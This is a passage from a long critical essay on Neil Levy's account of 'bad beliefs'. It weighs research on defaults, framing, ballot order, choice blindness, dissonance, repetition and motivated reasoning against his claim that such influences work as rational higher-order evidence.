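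Results from real pension schemes are less favourable to Levy. Germany introduced automatic enrolment for low-income employees in its public pension system. In *Opt-in or Opt-out*, Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter estimate that this raised participation by 23 percentage points, though most employees opted out. The effect was stronger among people who did not know whether they were enrolled, and someone unaware of being enrolled cannot be taking the enrolment as advice. In the Netherlands, Netspar's *The Effects of Nudging on Pension Savings Decisions* reports that people for whom a default may be unsuitable choose it just as often as others do. Levy could answer that they may not know it is unsuitable, which is when people most need advice. Still, if they were weighing the default against what they know of their own finances, one would expect some difference between the groups.

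### Frames

People can also choose differently when the same option is described in different ways. In the best-known example, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people.

| Wording | Certain option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved (72 percent chose this) | One-third chance that 600 will be saved, two-thirds chance that nobody will (28 percent) |
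| Deaths | 400 people will die (22 percent chose this) | One-third chance that nobody will die, two-thirds chance that 600 will (78 percent) |

The two certain options have the same outcome, and so do the two risky ones. Yet a large majority preferred certainty in one version and risk in the other. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people avoid risk when they think about gains and seek it when they think about losses. Because only the wording differs, most psychologists have treated the reversal as plainly irrational.

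Levy replies that the wording changes the higher-order evidence, and he compares it to a friend's advice. A diner may go to restaurant A because her friend recommended it, when she would have gone to B if her friend had recommended B. Nobody calls her irrational for that, even though the advice doesn't change the restaurants.

A frame can serve as evidence only if the speaker's choice of it reveals something. Sher and McKenzie (2006) found that people are more likely to describe a research and development team by its success rate, rather than its failure rate, if they think highly of the team. Suppose that admirers of a team mention its success rate 80 percent of the time and other people do so 40 percent of the time. A listener who starts out 50 percent confident that the speaker is an admirer should become about 67 percent confident after hearing the success rate, even though the failure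 rate would have been a logically equivalent description.

A speaker's opinion is useful to a listener because the speaker may know what counts as normal. Someone who hears that 30 of a team's 50 projects succeeded may not know whether that is good. McKenzie and Nelson (2003), whose work the AFM describes, showed that a speaker's choice of frame conveys what he is comparing things with, and that listeners pick this up. According to the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, doctors also convey information through their choice of frame. A doctor who tells a patient that 90 percent of people survive an operation suggests that it is worth having, while one who says that 10 percent die suggests the opposite.

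The disease problem is a harder case because both options in each version use the same vocabulary, so the wording does not obviously single one out. Levy could point out that the certain option is described wholly favourably in one version ("will be saved") and wholly unfavourably in the other ("will die"), while the risky option always mixes good news with bad. A reader might take this as a hint about the certain option. But she already has every relevant number, and one subtraction shows that saving 200 of 600 people means losing 400. She could learn from the hint only how someone else feels about the same numbers. Whether that should move half the participants from one option to the other depends on how much they trust an unnamed author whose opinion they have no special reason to value.

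### Ballot order

Candidates at the top of a ballot get a small advantage, which occasionally decides an election. In Australia, where voting is compulsory and voters must number every candidate, some people number them from top to bottom. Australians call this the donkey vote, and Levy's earlier article cites an estimate that it makes up 0.7 percent of votes.

The philosopher John Doris uses ballot order as his main example of an influence that threatens people's ability to govern themselves. Officials usually draw the order by lot, so a candidate's position has nothing to do with her quality. A voter swayed by it is responding to something that is no reason to vote for anyone, and Doris calls the processes behind such influences "deeply unintelligent". (Levy points out that Doris takes the phrase from Keith Stanovich, who wrote only that they are so "in some sense".)

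Levy agrees that ballot position is unreliable evidence but argues that it is still evidence. People usually put the most important item first, as news programmes do with their headlines, so being first normally suggests importance. Election officials may accidentally convey a recommendation through the order in which they list candidates. Levy also cites Pasek and colleagues (2014), who found that ballot order affects only voters who have no real preference between the candidates or who know little about them. Other voters ignore it, as they would ignore a stranger's tip on a subject they knew well.

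This finding supports Levy's argument less than he suggests. Any weak influence, rational or not, will change the votes only of people who are close to undecided. A habit of breaking ties by picking the nearest name, for example, would affect only voters without a preference. Levy concedes that he knows of no direct evidence that voters take position as a recommendation. In an earlier article he accepts that some donkey voters want only to finish quickly or to protest against compulsory voting. Voters who know that officials draw the order by lot have no reason to give position any weight, and an experiment could test whether they ignore it.

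### Mental load

Cues like these seem to have more influence on people who are tired, stressed or multitasking. Psychologists have often taken this as a sign that the cues exploit laziness. Ansher and colleagues (2014) concluded that defaults both offer a recommendation and take advantage of dispositions that are not rational. The reasoning is that if defaults worked only as advice, rested people would follow them as readily as tired people.

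Levy calls this a mistake. People should rely more on testimony when they are less able to judge for themselves, and a tired person is temporarily less expert. Suppose a shopper choosing between two phone contracts can identify the better one 80 percent of the time, and the shop's default is the better one 65 percent of the time. If she disagrees with the default, the odds are about 2 to 1 that she is right, so she should trust herself. If exhaustion lowers her reliability to 60 percent, the odds turn slightly against her, and she should accept the default.

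The argument shows that a stronger effect under load is compatible with rationality, but not that load has this effect *because* people know their judgment is impaired, since a lazy shopper would act in the same way. To tell the two explanations apart, experimenters would have to vary the source as well as the load. A tired but rational person should rely more on a trustworthy recommendation but no more on one from a source she distrusts, since fatigue does not make that source any better. But judging sources also takes effort, so fatigue may weaken the scrutiny on which Levy relies. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) gives the example of a traveller who accepts the default tip in a taxi because she is about to miss her flight. The taxi firm gains from a large tip, so the default is poor advice, and she probably does not take it as advice anyway.

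Recent work suggests that laziness does not fully explain the effect of defaults either. Sullivan, Breslav and colleagues (2025), in *The golden halo of defaults in simple choices*, tracked people's eye movements as they chose between two options, and fitted models of the decision process to the results. Defaults changed what people attended to and added to the value they placed on the default option, rather than triggering quick, effortless choices. People even took more time and effort when there was a default, according to LSE, where one of the researchers works.

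Defaults added value to an option, as a recommendation should. They also had limited effect when they conflicted with people's goals, as one would expect if people weighed them with other considerations. But the added value changed choices when the default was something enjoyable, and had limited effect when it was merely useful. Advice about useful things should carry at least as much weight as advice about enjoyable ones, so the pattern does not look like simple deference.

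### Cues that people know to be random

Gadsby thinks that experiments like these leave open the central question of whether people respond to a default *as* evidence. A default could be evidence, and people could respond to it, without treating it as evidence. He calls a process arational if it does not respond to evidence at all. To test how people treat a default, he proposes telling them that someone picked it at random. They were treating it as evidence if it then stops influencing them, and not otherwise.

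Levy accepts the test and predicts that participants "will be discerning". He is confident that such news would weaken the effect but unsure whether it should remove the effect altogether. He says that depends on how credible participants find the original cue and the information that undermines it.

The AFM had already run much the same experiment. In spring 2020 it gave 1,076 members of a Dutch consumer panel two hypothetical choices about their pension fund: whether it should invest more sustainably, and whether it should protect itself more against changes in interest rates. Each person made one choice with nothing preselected and one with an option already selected. Half of the people with a preselected option also read a sentence saying that it had been randomly allocated. Averaged over both topics, the results were these:

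| Option already selected | People choosing to change the fund's policy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.4 percent |
| Change the policy | 70.1 percent |
| Change the policy, labelled random | 63.5 percent |
| Keep the policy | 23.8 percent |
| Keep the policy, labelled random | 27.7 percent |

Switching the ordinary default from "keep" to "change" moved 46 percent of people. When the default was labeled random, and so offered no advice, the switch still moved about 36 percent. The label therefore removed less than a quarter of the effect, and neither of the two drops was statistically significant. But the effect shrank in all four comparisons, which suggests that advice plays some part.

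Levy might say that people skimmed the sentence or did not believe it, although those who saw it took slightly longer to answer. He might also say that the choices were hypothetical, so nobody had much reason to think hard. Neither answer explains the results for financial knowledge. People who got all three test questions on finance wrong followed defaults far more than people who got all three right, as Levy would expect, since they needed advice more. Yet a default in favour of change moved the least knowledgeable group by 38 points normally and 36 points when labelled random, compared with 16 and 9 points for the most knowledgeable group. The people who followed the default most seem to have been the least sensitive to whether it was informative. This result is tentative because the least knowledgeable group contained only about 100 people.

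Dhingra and colleagues (2012), in *Default pull*, report a similar result with money at stake. A default that looked accidental, and so gave participants no information, changed the average amount they gave away by up to 17 percent of what they had. The researchers suggest that people who are unsure what they want start from the default and ask themselves whether they prefer it.

Numbers can work in the same way. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) showed participants a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among people who saw 65. Psychologists call the starting number an anchor.

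In his earlier article, Levy listed anchoring, along with defaults and framing, as an effect that works like testimony. That is plausible when someone chooses the anchor. A question such as "Is it more or less than 65 percent?" normally implies that 65 is a reasonable figure to consider, and a seller's asking price may be evidence of what a house is worth. The experimenters used the wheel to rule out that inference. As far as participants knew, the number came from chance, so it should have had no effect on their estimates. Levy cannot easily reply that they doubted this, since they had watched the wheel spin. One common explanation is that the number brings to mind facts that fit it, so people who start from 65 think of more reasons for a high figure. They do draw on evidence they have, but which evidence they use depends on a meaningless number.

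Levy's argument does not require every effect to be rational. He allows that some nudges may not be directly rational, and anchors could be among them. Defaults are a bigger problem for his argument because they were his best case. The evidence now suggests that people treat a default partly as advice and are quite good at noticing when the adviser's interests differ from theirs, but that they also tend to stay with whatever option is in front of them.

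### How large the effects are

Estimates of how much nudges change behaviour have fallen sharply. Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d), usually considered small to medium. They also found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results and leave out null ones. Later that year, Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data with a method that corrects for this bias and estimated the average effect at 0.04, with a range of uncertainty that reached zero. They also found that effects varied a great deal, so some nudges may work well although the average one does little.

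DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided the problem by obtaining data from all 126 trials that two large American nudge units had run, covering 23 million people. The nudges in these trials raised the share of people taking the desired action by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. The researchers attributed about 70 percent of the gap to publication bias, made worse by small samples.

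Defaults seem to be stronger than most nudges. In a meta-analysis of 58 default studies, Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) found an average effect of 0.68. The effect was larger when the default conveyed endorsement or seemed to be what people already had, which gives Levy some support. However, they did not correct for publication bias as severely as Maier and colleagues did. The effects of defaults may fade over time. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi and colleagues (2024) followed nine American workplace pension plans and estimated that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by only 0.6 percent of income, partly because many people withdraw the money when they change jobs.

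Small effects are consistent with Levy's account of how nudges work, since a hint from an unknown source should not move rational people far. Small effects are more of a problem for his hope of improving people's beliefs by changing the signals around them. A change that moves one person in seventy will not do much to reduce climate scepticism unless many such signals work together.

### Reasons and autonomy

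Many critics' main objection to nudging is that it undermines autonomy, a person's capacity to govern herself. *Nudging for Health* quotes the philosopher Luc Bovens, who says that people subject to these mechanisms are "not fully in control" of their actions. If nudges bypass a person's reasoning, officials who use them are managing her instead of persuading her. Thaler and Sunstein answer that some nudging is unavoidable, because forms must have some layout and shops must put something at eye level, so it may as well do some good.

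Levy accepts that autonomy matters, even though he thinks individuals can work out little alone. People usually know their own values better than others do, he says, and they have a right to make their own mistakes when the harm falls mainly on themselves. He argues that nudges respect autonomy because they give people reasons. The order of candidates on a ballot paper is already an accidental recommendation, and so is a badly chosen default. Someone who refuses to change them, out of respect for people's reasoning, leaves misleading testimony in place. Levy therefore thinks that changing them respects people's reasoning more than leaving them alone, contrary to what opponents of nudging believe.

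Levy takes no position on nudges that deceive, such as fake potholes painted on a road to slow drivers. If these are wrong, he says, it is because they are lies. They do not bypass reasoning, since a driver who brakes for what looks like a pothole is responding to evidence.

Geoff Keeling criticized an earlier version of this argument in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. In *Nudges in a post-truth world* (2017), Levy had defended what he called nudges to reason, which make people more responsive to good evidence, such as having them hear an unwelcome fact from someone on their own political side. Keeling (2017), in *Autonomy, Nudging and Post-Truth Politics*, objects that a nudge can wrong people without bypassing their reasoning. Suppose that someone would rightly choose option A if she knew either one of two facts, but option B if she knew both. Hiding one fact from her would lead her to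 choose A, even though her reasoning works perfectly. Keeling also imagines a law that makes a partisan newspaper print arguments for the other side. He thinks it would disrespect the readers by assuming that they could not have chosen their sources sensibly without help.

In *Nudges to reason*, Levy (2017) grants that nudges can deceive but replies that arguments can too, so critics of nudging need to identify a fault that other ways of changing minds do not share. He denies that the newspaper law involves deception or coercion, because readers may skip the articles they dislike.

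This is a good answer to Keeling, but it relies on the claim that nudges work by giving reasons. If the AFM's results are typical, most of a default's effect does not come from advice. An official who sets a default and expects people to stay with it out of inertia is not giving them a reason, however good the option is. Levy's defence would then cover only the part of the effect that depends on people taking the default as a recommendation.

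Rie Iizuka and Chie Kobayashi, two contributors to the symposium on Levy's book, argue that a nudge must be transparent as well as honest, a requirement that might close this gap. Otherwise, they say, people will find it hard to resist and cannot judge whether it serves their own idea of a good life. Levy replies that explaining a recommendation is often good, whether or not it is a nudge, but that the context usually makes an explanation unnecessary. People understand that a default on a pension plan is meant to balance their income now against income in retirement.

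Experiments suggest that explaining a default does little to weaken its effect. Medical Xpress (2017) describes one in which people chose between a healthy and an indulgent drink. Half were told in advance that the default would make one of the drinks a more likely choice, and they chose in the same proportions as the others. In this and related experiments, people judged a default fairer and more ethical when they knew its purpose, and were more willing to deal again with someone who had been open about it. The American Marketing Association's *Managing Defaults*, a summary by the researchers, reports that defaults still worked after disclosure in several kinds of decision.

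Levy's account can explain why choices stay the same when a default is disclosed. As *Transparency effects on policy compliance* points out, disclosure turns an implicit recommendation into an explicit one and may suggest that the adviser has nothing to hide, so it could even strengthen the default. Inertia explains the result just as easily, because people who don't bother to change an option won't do so because of an announcement. Disclosure makes nudging more honest in either case, but unchanged choices don't prove that people have considered the advice and agreed with it.

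Even people who reason well about a nudge may have grounds for complaint. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, agrees with Levy that a nudged person can reason well, since many of the rules of thumb she uses are good and she can drop them when she sees a better way. But designers can then rely on her good reasoning to lead her towards their own goals. Iizuka and Kobayashi also ask who the designers should be, a question Levy admits he neglected. He says people may reasonably suspect that a nudge serves some other part of the population, and lose trust in the institution behind it. He recommends involving a wider range of people in designing nudges, so that the interests of marginalised groups count.

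## Belief change that people do not notice

Levy thinks a party label or a preselected option can easily change someone's mind because many beliefs are shallow. A person would readily give up a shallow belief if the cues supporting it changed, perhaps without noticing and without any new evidence about the subject. Even a fervently defended belief can be shallow. Other beliefs run deep, he says, because they are bound up with the kind of person the believer is, or because they are hard to overwrite.

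Levy takes the idea from research on vision. People feel that they have a detailed picture of the scene in front of them, but they seem to store little of it and look again when they need a detail. In one experiment, a screen showed constantly changing nonsense, with real words appearing only where the reader's eyes were about to land. Readers thought they were looking at an ordinary, unchanging page. Experiments on change blindness show that people miss large changes too. In one, some passers-by talking to a stranger in the street did not notice when a different person took the stranger's place.

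It makes sense to remember little about our surroundings when we can look at them, since looking takes little effort and gives us current information. Levy thinks people treat their opinions in much the same way. When asked what they believe, they look for cues in their own behaviour and that of people like them, and put together an answer on the spot. Memory does little to stop the answer from changing. A Republican who once swore never to support Trump may remember little beyond the words, and can easily add conditions he never stated, such as "unless he becomes more presidential".

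The analogy with change blindness has limits. People could store two images in detail and still fail to compare them, so change blindness does not prove that they store little. Levy acknowledges that other explanations would fit the data, and he prefers his own partly because it fits his wider account of how humans share out knowledge. Also, a reader who looks at a page again sees the page itself, whereas a voter who consults her own past behaviour to find out what she thinks of a tax learns something about herself and may not learn anything about the tax.

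### The Swedish election survey

The most striking evidence for shallow political beliefs comes from choice blindness, the failure to notice that an experimenter has swapped one's choice for another. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, tested voters for it in Malmö and Lund late in the 2010 Swedish election campaign. Participants said how they intended to vote, then marked how far they agreed with 12 statements that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, such as "Gasoline taxes should be increased". Meanwhile, the experimenter secretly filled in a second sheet that favoured the other side and stuck it over the participant's answers by pressing a notebook onto the page.

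The 113 people who got this treatment each had about seven answers altered, by an average of 36 millimetres on a 100-millimetre line. The experimenter asked each person to explain roughly four of the altered answers. People corrected 22 percent of these and defended the rest, often with well-informed arguments. Almost half of the people corrected nothing. Those who made corrections said they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the line, and only one person suspected a trick. People who described themselves as politically engaged, or as certain of their views, were no better at noticing the changes.

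The experimenter then added up the answers, and 92 percent of participants accepted a total that placed them in the opposite camp. When they stated their voting intention again, it had moved towards that camp by an average of 16 millimetres, compared with 2 millimetres in a group whose answers were unaltered. Ten percent switched from one coalition to the other, and 19 percent went from a definite intention to undecided. Hall and colleagues' headline figure, that 48 percent were open to changing sides, also includes people who were undecided from the start.

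### Whether a past answer is evidence

Levy interprets these results as a response to evidence. People usually decide what they believe by considering the evidence on the subject, and he thinks the answer to "What do I think?" is itself higher-order evidence. A sheet that appears to be in one's own handwriting is good evidence of what one thinks.

Participants were right to trust the form as evidence of what they had marked. If a person's memory of her answers is right 90 percent of the time and a form correctly shows what she marked 99 percent of the time, then when the two disagree, the odds are 11 to 1 that her memory is wrong (0.10 × 0.99 against 0.90 × 0.01).

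The form is weaker evidence about gasoline taxes. Her past answer is evidence about the tax only if she was likely to be right, like testimony from someone exactly as reliable as she is. If she has forgotten her reasons, that testimony may be the best she has. If she remembers them, the answer adds nothing, because she has already counted those reasons. If she thinks the question through again and reaches the opposite view, the form gives her a reason to be undecided, provided she trusts her present judgment as much as her earlier one, but no reason to argue confidently for the form's side. On policy questions that depend mainly on her values, her past answer may be a useful reminder, but only of her own priorities.

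The form may not be the only cause of the change, however. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, found that such changes can last, and attributed them both to people's false beliefs about their earlier answers and to the reasons they made up to justify those answers. Strandberg (2020), in *The malleability of political attitudes*, also concluded that this made-up reasoning contributes much to the change. A person who explains why gasoline taxes should fall has to think of arguments for lowering them. Those arguments are relevant to the policy, but she has thought of arguments for only one side and may give them more weight than they deserve.

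### Noticing without saying so

If people accept altered answers because they trust the procedure, they should accept fewer when they have reason to doubt it. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, tested this with 77 students who chose between pairs of faces on a computer. Partway through, some saw a fake Windows error, and an actor playing the experimenter came to fix it, either confidently or while admitting that he lacked the skills. The groups had not differed before the error, but at the next swap, 44 percent of those who met the incompetent experimenter reported it, compared with 11 percent of those who met the competent one and 13 percent of those who saw no error. By the last swap, the gap had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant. Each group had only about 25 people.

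Levy should expect this, but politeness could also explain it. People may notice a swap and say nothing, and correcting someone who has just bungled a repair is less awkward. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes two experiments, with 64 participants in all, that looked for silent noticing. Pupils widen when people are surprised, and participants' pupils widened at swapped pictures whether or not they reported the swap. They also indicated afterwards that they had noticed swaps they had not mentioned. The researchers doubt that choice blindness shows much about how well people know their own minds.

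Those participants were choosing between photographs or faces, with little at stake. Politeness is a less convincing explanation of the Swedish results, because people who had privately noticed the trick would have had little reason to change their voting intentions. But voting intentions did not change in Argentina, where Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues altered people's answers to political statements (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 2017). Participants were also less confident in altered answers than in their real ones, even when they did not notice the alteration. Levy cites this study as a replication of choice blindness, but the lower confidence suggests that people kept some trace of their original opinions.

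In *I once was blind*, McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025) also used this method to change religious attitudes. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made both Democrats and Republicans see themselves as more open to the opposing candidate, at least temporarily. The researchers suggest that people read their own survey answers and infer the reasons behind them, which is close to Levy's interpretation.

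### Essays against one's own view

Levy's other evidence about people's own behaviour comes from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent thoughts or acting against one's attitudes. In a typical experiment, students write an essay in favour of something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. Some feel free to refuse, while others write for pay or follow instructions. In the classic studies, those who felt free to refuse supported the fee increase more afterwards than the others did. Levy argues that they could not attribute the essay to money or pressure, so they took it as evidence that they did not much mind the idea.

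He warned readers not to rely heavily on these studies, because their samples were often tiny, but he was cautiously optimistic about a large replication that was then under way. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, reported the outcome. Their 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 people. The experiment they adapted had used ten people per condition. Students rated their support for an unpopular university policy, in most places a rise in tuition fees, and their freedom to refuse the essay, on scales from 1 to 9:

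| Essay | Felt freedom to refuse | Support afterwards | Rise in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the policy, with a reminder that they could refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | 1.00 |
| For the policy, on instruction | 4.44 | 2.66 | 0.97 |
| On other topics, with a reminder that they could refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | 0.47 |

Writing in favour of the policy raised support slightly, by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with writing about something else. Whether students were free to refuse made no difference, which is a problem for Levy's explanation. An essay that a student chose to write may be evidence of her opinions, but one she was told to write is much weaker evidence, so choosing should have changed her view of herself more.

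Critics pointed out that the students who followed instructions still felt fairly free, with an average rating near the middle of the scale. The replicators replied in *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) that the equivalent groups in nine earlier studies had reported feeling even freer, and that researchers had counted those studies as support for dissonance theory. The replicators claim only to have cast doubt on this way of producing dissonance, not to have refuted the theory.

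The simplest explanation of the small remaining effect is that students persuaded themselves by thinking of arguments. Vaidis and colleagues could not rule this out, though they noted that writing against their own view made students feel more conflicted, as dissonance theory predicts. But the students who felt most conflicted ended up supporting the policy least, which is not what we would expect if they changed their minds to relieve discomfort. If students did persuade themselves, they were responding to reasons about tuition fees rather than inferring what they believed. The results also do not show that their opinions were easy to change, since the average student still strongly opposed the policy after writing in favour of it.

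### Neither rational nor irrational

Gadsby accepts that beliefs often change automatically, in small, unnoticed steps that accumulate, but he denies that the processes behind these changes are generally rational. A process that absorbs statements regardless of their source is not deference, because deferring to someone means trusting a source. If the process would absorb the output of a random word generator just as readily, it responds to language, not evidence, which makes it arational in his sense.

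Gadsby's clearest case, which involves no testimony, is an experiment in which Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020) assigned people to defend or prosecute an imaginary man charged with embezzlement. The defenders came to think better of his character, and more of them thought him innocent, although they had only prepared for a game in which they would press a key when a certain word appeared. In his reply, Levy allows that this process may be arational, but suggests that it may be reasonable to think well of someone you are about to defend. He claims only that *most* of the processes behind bad beliefs respond to evidence, so the dispute depends on processes that plausibly contribute to such beliefs, and Gadsby names three.

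#### Repetition

People rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen or heard it before. In the experiment that established this illusory truth effect, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) had students rate plausible general-knowledge statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Ratings of repeated statements rose, whether true or false, and ratings of new ones did not. Later experiments found the effect for implausible claims, conspiracy theories, claims that conflicted with people's politics, and claims labelled as disputed by fact-checkers. In a meta-analysis of 51 studies, Dechêne and colleagues (2010) found a difference of about half a standard deviation between repeated and new statements.

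Levy accepts that the effect is real and thinks it is "pretty rational". The more sources a claim has, the more likely it is to be true, and a claim with many sources will usually be familiar, so people can use familiarity as a proxy for the number of sources. This makes sense for someone who vaguely remembers hearing a claim but cannot say where.

The idea that familiarity indicates popularity does not explain why repetition increases belief when people know where they heard the claim. In the standard experiment, both encounters come from the same researchers, so the second adds no new source. Weaver and colleagues (2007) studied a situation closer to everyday life, in which one member of a group repeats an opinion. Listeners inferred that the opinion was more widespread, even when they knew that they were hearing the same person each time. They were judging popularity rather than truth,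 but popularity is what familiarity is supposed to indicate, and they did not fully use the better information they had about it.

Claims that people know to be false provide a similar test. Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repetition raised the truth ratings of statements that contradicted what participants knew, such as the statement that a sari is the pleated skirt Scots wear. Seeing that sentence a second time in an experiment provides almost no evidence about Scottish dress. As Levy could point out, a small change in a rating is not a new belief, and most people presumably still think the sentence is false. But a directly rational process would give this evidence almost no weight, so responding to familiarity looks ecologically rational instead.

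#### Automatic acceptance

According to the Spinozan theory, named after the philosopher Baruch Spinoza, people believe every statement they understand and reject some afterwards if they have the time and energy. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) tested this by giving people definitions of supposed Hopi words and telling them after each one whether it was true or false. On some trials they interrupted people while they were taking in this information. The interruptions did not affect people's memory of true definitions, but led them to misremember more false ones as true.

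Gadsby sees a difficulty here for Levy, who thinks that people under mental load should rely more on those they trust. The experimenters were the only people in the room to trust, and they had said that the definitions were false, yet participants under load forgot exactly that.

Levy replies that he has little confidence in the experiment, which had a small sample and comes from a period of lax methods in social psychology. He adds that automatic acceptance, if it happens at all, seems to happen only when people know nothing about the subject and have no reason to care. He sees nothing wrong with not thinking hard about "irrelevant nonsense".

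A preregistered replication largely supports Levy. Vorms and colleagues (2022) repeated the Hopi experiment with both plausible and implausible claims, and found no bias towards "true" for the implausible ones, which interrupted participants tended to treat as false. People therefore seem to judge a claim against what they already know from the moment they take it in, which makes the process sensitive to evidence. They can still be misled by plausible falsehoods, the kind that matter most for beliefs about vaccines or the climate.

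#### Discredited feedback

Wegner, Coulton and Wenzlaff (1985) gave people feedback on how well someone had done at a task, then told them that the feedback had been fixed in advance and had nothing to do with the person's performance. These participants still gave it some weight when judging how well the person had done and would do in future. So did people who had learned before seeing any feedback that it would be fake.

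Levy distrusts this study for the same reasons as Gilbert's, and points out that Wegner himself observed a reduction in the feedback's influence. He also argues, as he does about randomly set defaults, that the influence need not fall to zero if people have some doubt about the retraction. That is a fair point about the people who heard the truth only afterwards, because the experimenter had just admitted to deceiving them and they had some reason to doubt his retraction too. It does not apply to the people who knew from the start, because nobody had yet deceived them and they had no reason to count the feedback at all.

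Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies and found that misinformation still had a small effect after it was corrected. Corrections worked less well if the misinformation had come from a credible source, as Levy would expect, or if people had heard it several times.

Levy and Gadsby could both accept that a process can respond partly to evidence, as people's responses to randomly set defaults also suggest, and still be swayed by things that are not evidence. Whether such a process is called "rational" or "arational" matters less than how much those other things sway it, and in most of these experiments the effect is small. It is harder to say whether such small effects add up to something large over years of repetition, because laboratory studies rarely follow people for more than a few weeks.

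### The scientist in a conservative town

Kathleen Murphy-Hollies and Chiara Caporuscio, who also contributed to the symposium on Levy's book, doubt that beliefs are shallow. They imagine a left-leaning scientist who moves to a conservative town where everyone thinks climate change is a hoax. The cues around her have changed completely, but she will not suddenly agree with her neighbours. They conclude that Levy has left out the believer, along with her virtues, vices and responsibility for what she believes.

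Levy replies that shallow beliefs shift quickly and easily when the cues a person regards as authoritative change, but not in response to just any change of cues. The scientist's new neighbours have no authority for her, and her old sources are still there. This fits the finding by Hall and colleagues that about half of the Swedish voters who kept their voting intentions despite the altered score cited their ideological identity or how they had voted before.

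The reply makes the thesis more plausible but also narrower. A person's beliefs about the climate may be easy to change, but only through sources she trusts, and that trust seems fairly deep. The reply also makes the thesis harder to test. If researchers infer which cues someone trusts from which ones change her mind, no result could count against Levy. They would have to measure her trust before changing the cues.

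Levy adds that if the scientist made friends with her neighbours, her beliefs would probably shift gradually, because the behaviour of people one respects is evidence. Her beliefs may well shift in this way, but that does not fit easily with his view that a climate scientist can disregard millions of dissenting laypeople. If she is a climate scientist, getting to know a few neighbours well may show her that they are honest and kind, but it gives her no reason to think they know more about the climate than she does.

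## Motivated reasoning as the rival explanation

The scientist who makes friends in the conservative town might come to share their view because she respects their judgment, as Levy thinks, or because she finds it unpleasant to disagree with friends about something they care about. Dan Kahan's theory of identity-protective cognition, the best-known rival to Levy's account, is based on this second kind of pressure. It holds that people unconsciously interpret evidence so as to keep their beliefs in line with those of the groups they depend on. Levy replies that people are "trying to find out, not just to fit in".

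### Why a false belief can pay

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) argue in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* that an ordinary person's opinion about global warming has no effect on the climate, so being wrong does her no harm. But if her friends and colleagues treat the opinion as a sign of whose side she is on, she could lose their trust, her standing and even her job by disagreeing with them. It therefore serves her interests to agree with her group whatever the evidence shows. If everyone does this, the citizens of a democracy will struggle to agree on the facts about the risks they face.

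Kahan and his co-authors call this kind of reasoning "expressively rational", so they too think that people with bad beliefs are rational in a sense. They mean that the belief serves the believer's interests, whereas Levy means that it fits her evidence.

On the blog of his Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan writes that few people define themselves by ideology. The groups that matter are mainly the people they are close to, who tend to share values that have political significance, so party is a convenient stand-in for these groups.

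Kahan also agrees with Levy about much. He and his co-authors think that people use far more science than they could understand, because they are good at working out who knows what, usually by consulting people who share their outlook. They think this breaks down only when a factual claim becomes a badge of membership in one of two opposed groups, and that few claims do. Americans do not divide by party, for example, over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections.

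Some of Kahan's evidence comes from a test of basic scientific knowledge called Ordinary Science Intelligence, which Levy describes in *What Should We Believe about Belief?*, the first chapter of *Bad Beliefs*. People who score well are more likely to know that electrons are smaller than atoms. Among liberals, they are also more likely to accept climate science, but among conservatives they are not. High scores also do not predict acceptance of evolution among very religious people.

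These correlations are evidence against ignorance as the explanation, but they do not establish motivated reasoning. Conservatives who know a lot about science may also follow politics closely, and so hear more from conservative commentators. Kahan needed an experiment in which everyone saw the same information.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

The researchers gave 1,111 American adults the results of an invented study and asked what it showed. In one version, the study had tested a cream for skin rashes:

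| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or more likely to get worse than people who did not. Most people take a shortcut that makes the cream seem to work. They may compare the 223 users who got better with the 75 who got worse, or with the 107 non-users who got better. But the study had 298 users and only 128 non-users, so the raw counts are misleading. The users did worse, because only about 75 percent of them got better (223 of 298), compared with 84 percent of non-users (107 of 128).

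Other participants saw the same four numbers as results from cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns, with one column for cities where crime rose and another for cities where it fell. For both topics, the researchers swapped the column headings for some participants, which reversed the right answer.

Fifty-nine percent of participants got the problem wrong. The researchers also gave everyone a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. In the skin cream versions, numerate people did better and politics made no difference. In the gun versions, liberal Democrats did better when the right answer was that the bans reduced crime, and conservative Republicans did better when it was that the bans increased crime. The estimated gap in the chance of answering correctly, between partisans whose politics fit the right answer and those whose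 politics didn't, was 25 percentage points among people who got three numeracy questions right and 45 points among people who got seven right.

Numeracy increased the gap because it helped people mainly when they welcomed the right answer. Numerate liberals were 32 points more likely than less numerate ones to see that the bans had reduced crime, but only 11 points more likely to see that they had increased it, and the second difference could not be distinguished from zero. Kahan and his co-authors explain this by the effort the problem requires. On their account, a numerate person who likes the shortcut's answer stops there, like everyone else, but if she dislikes it, she keeps working and finds the right one.

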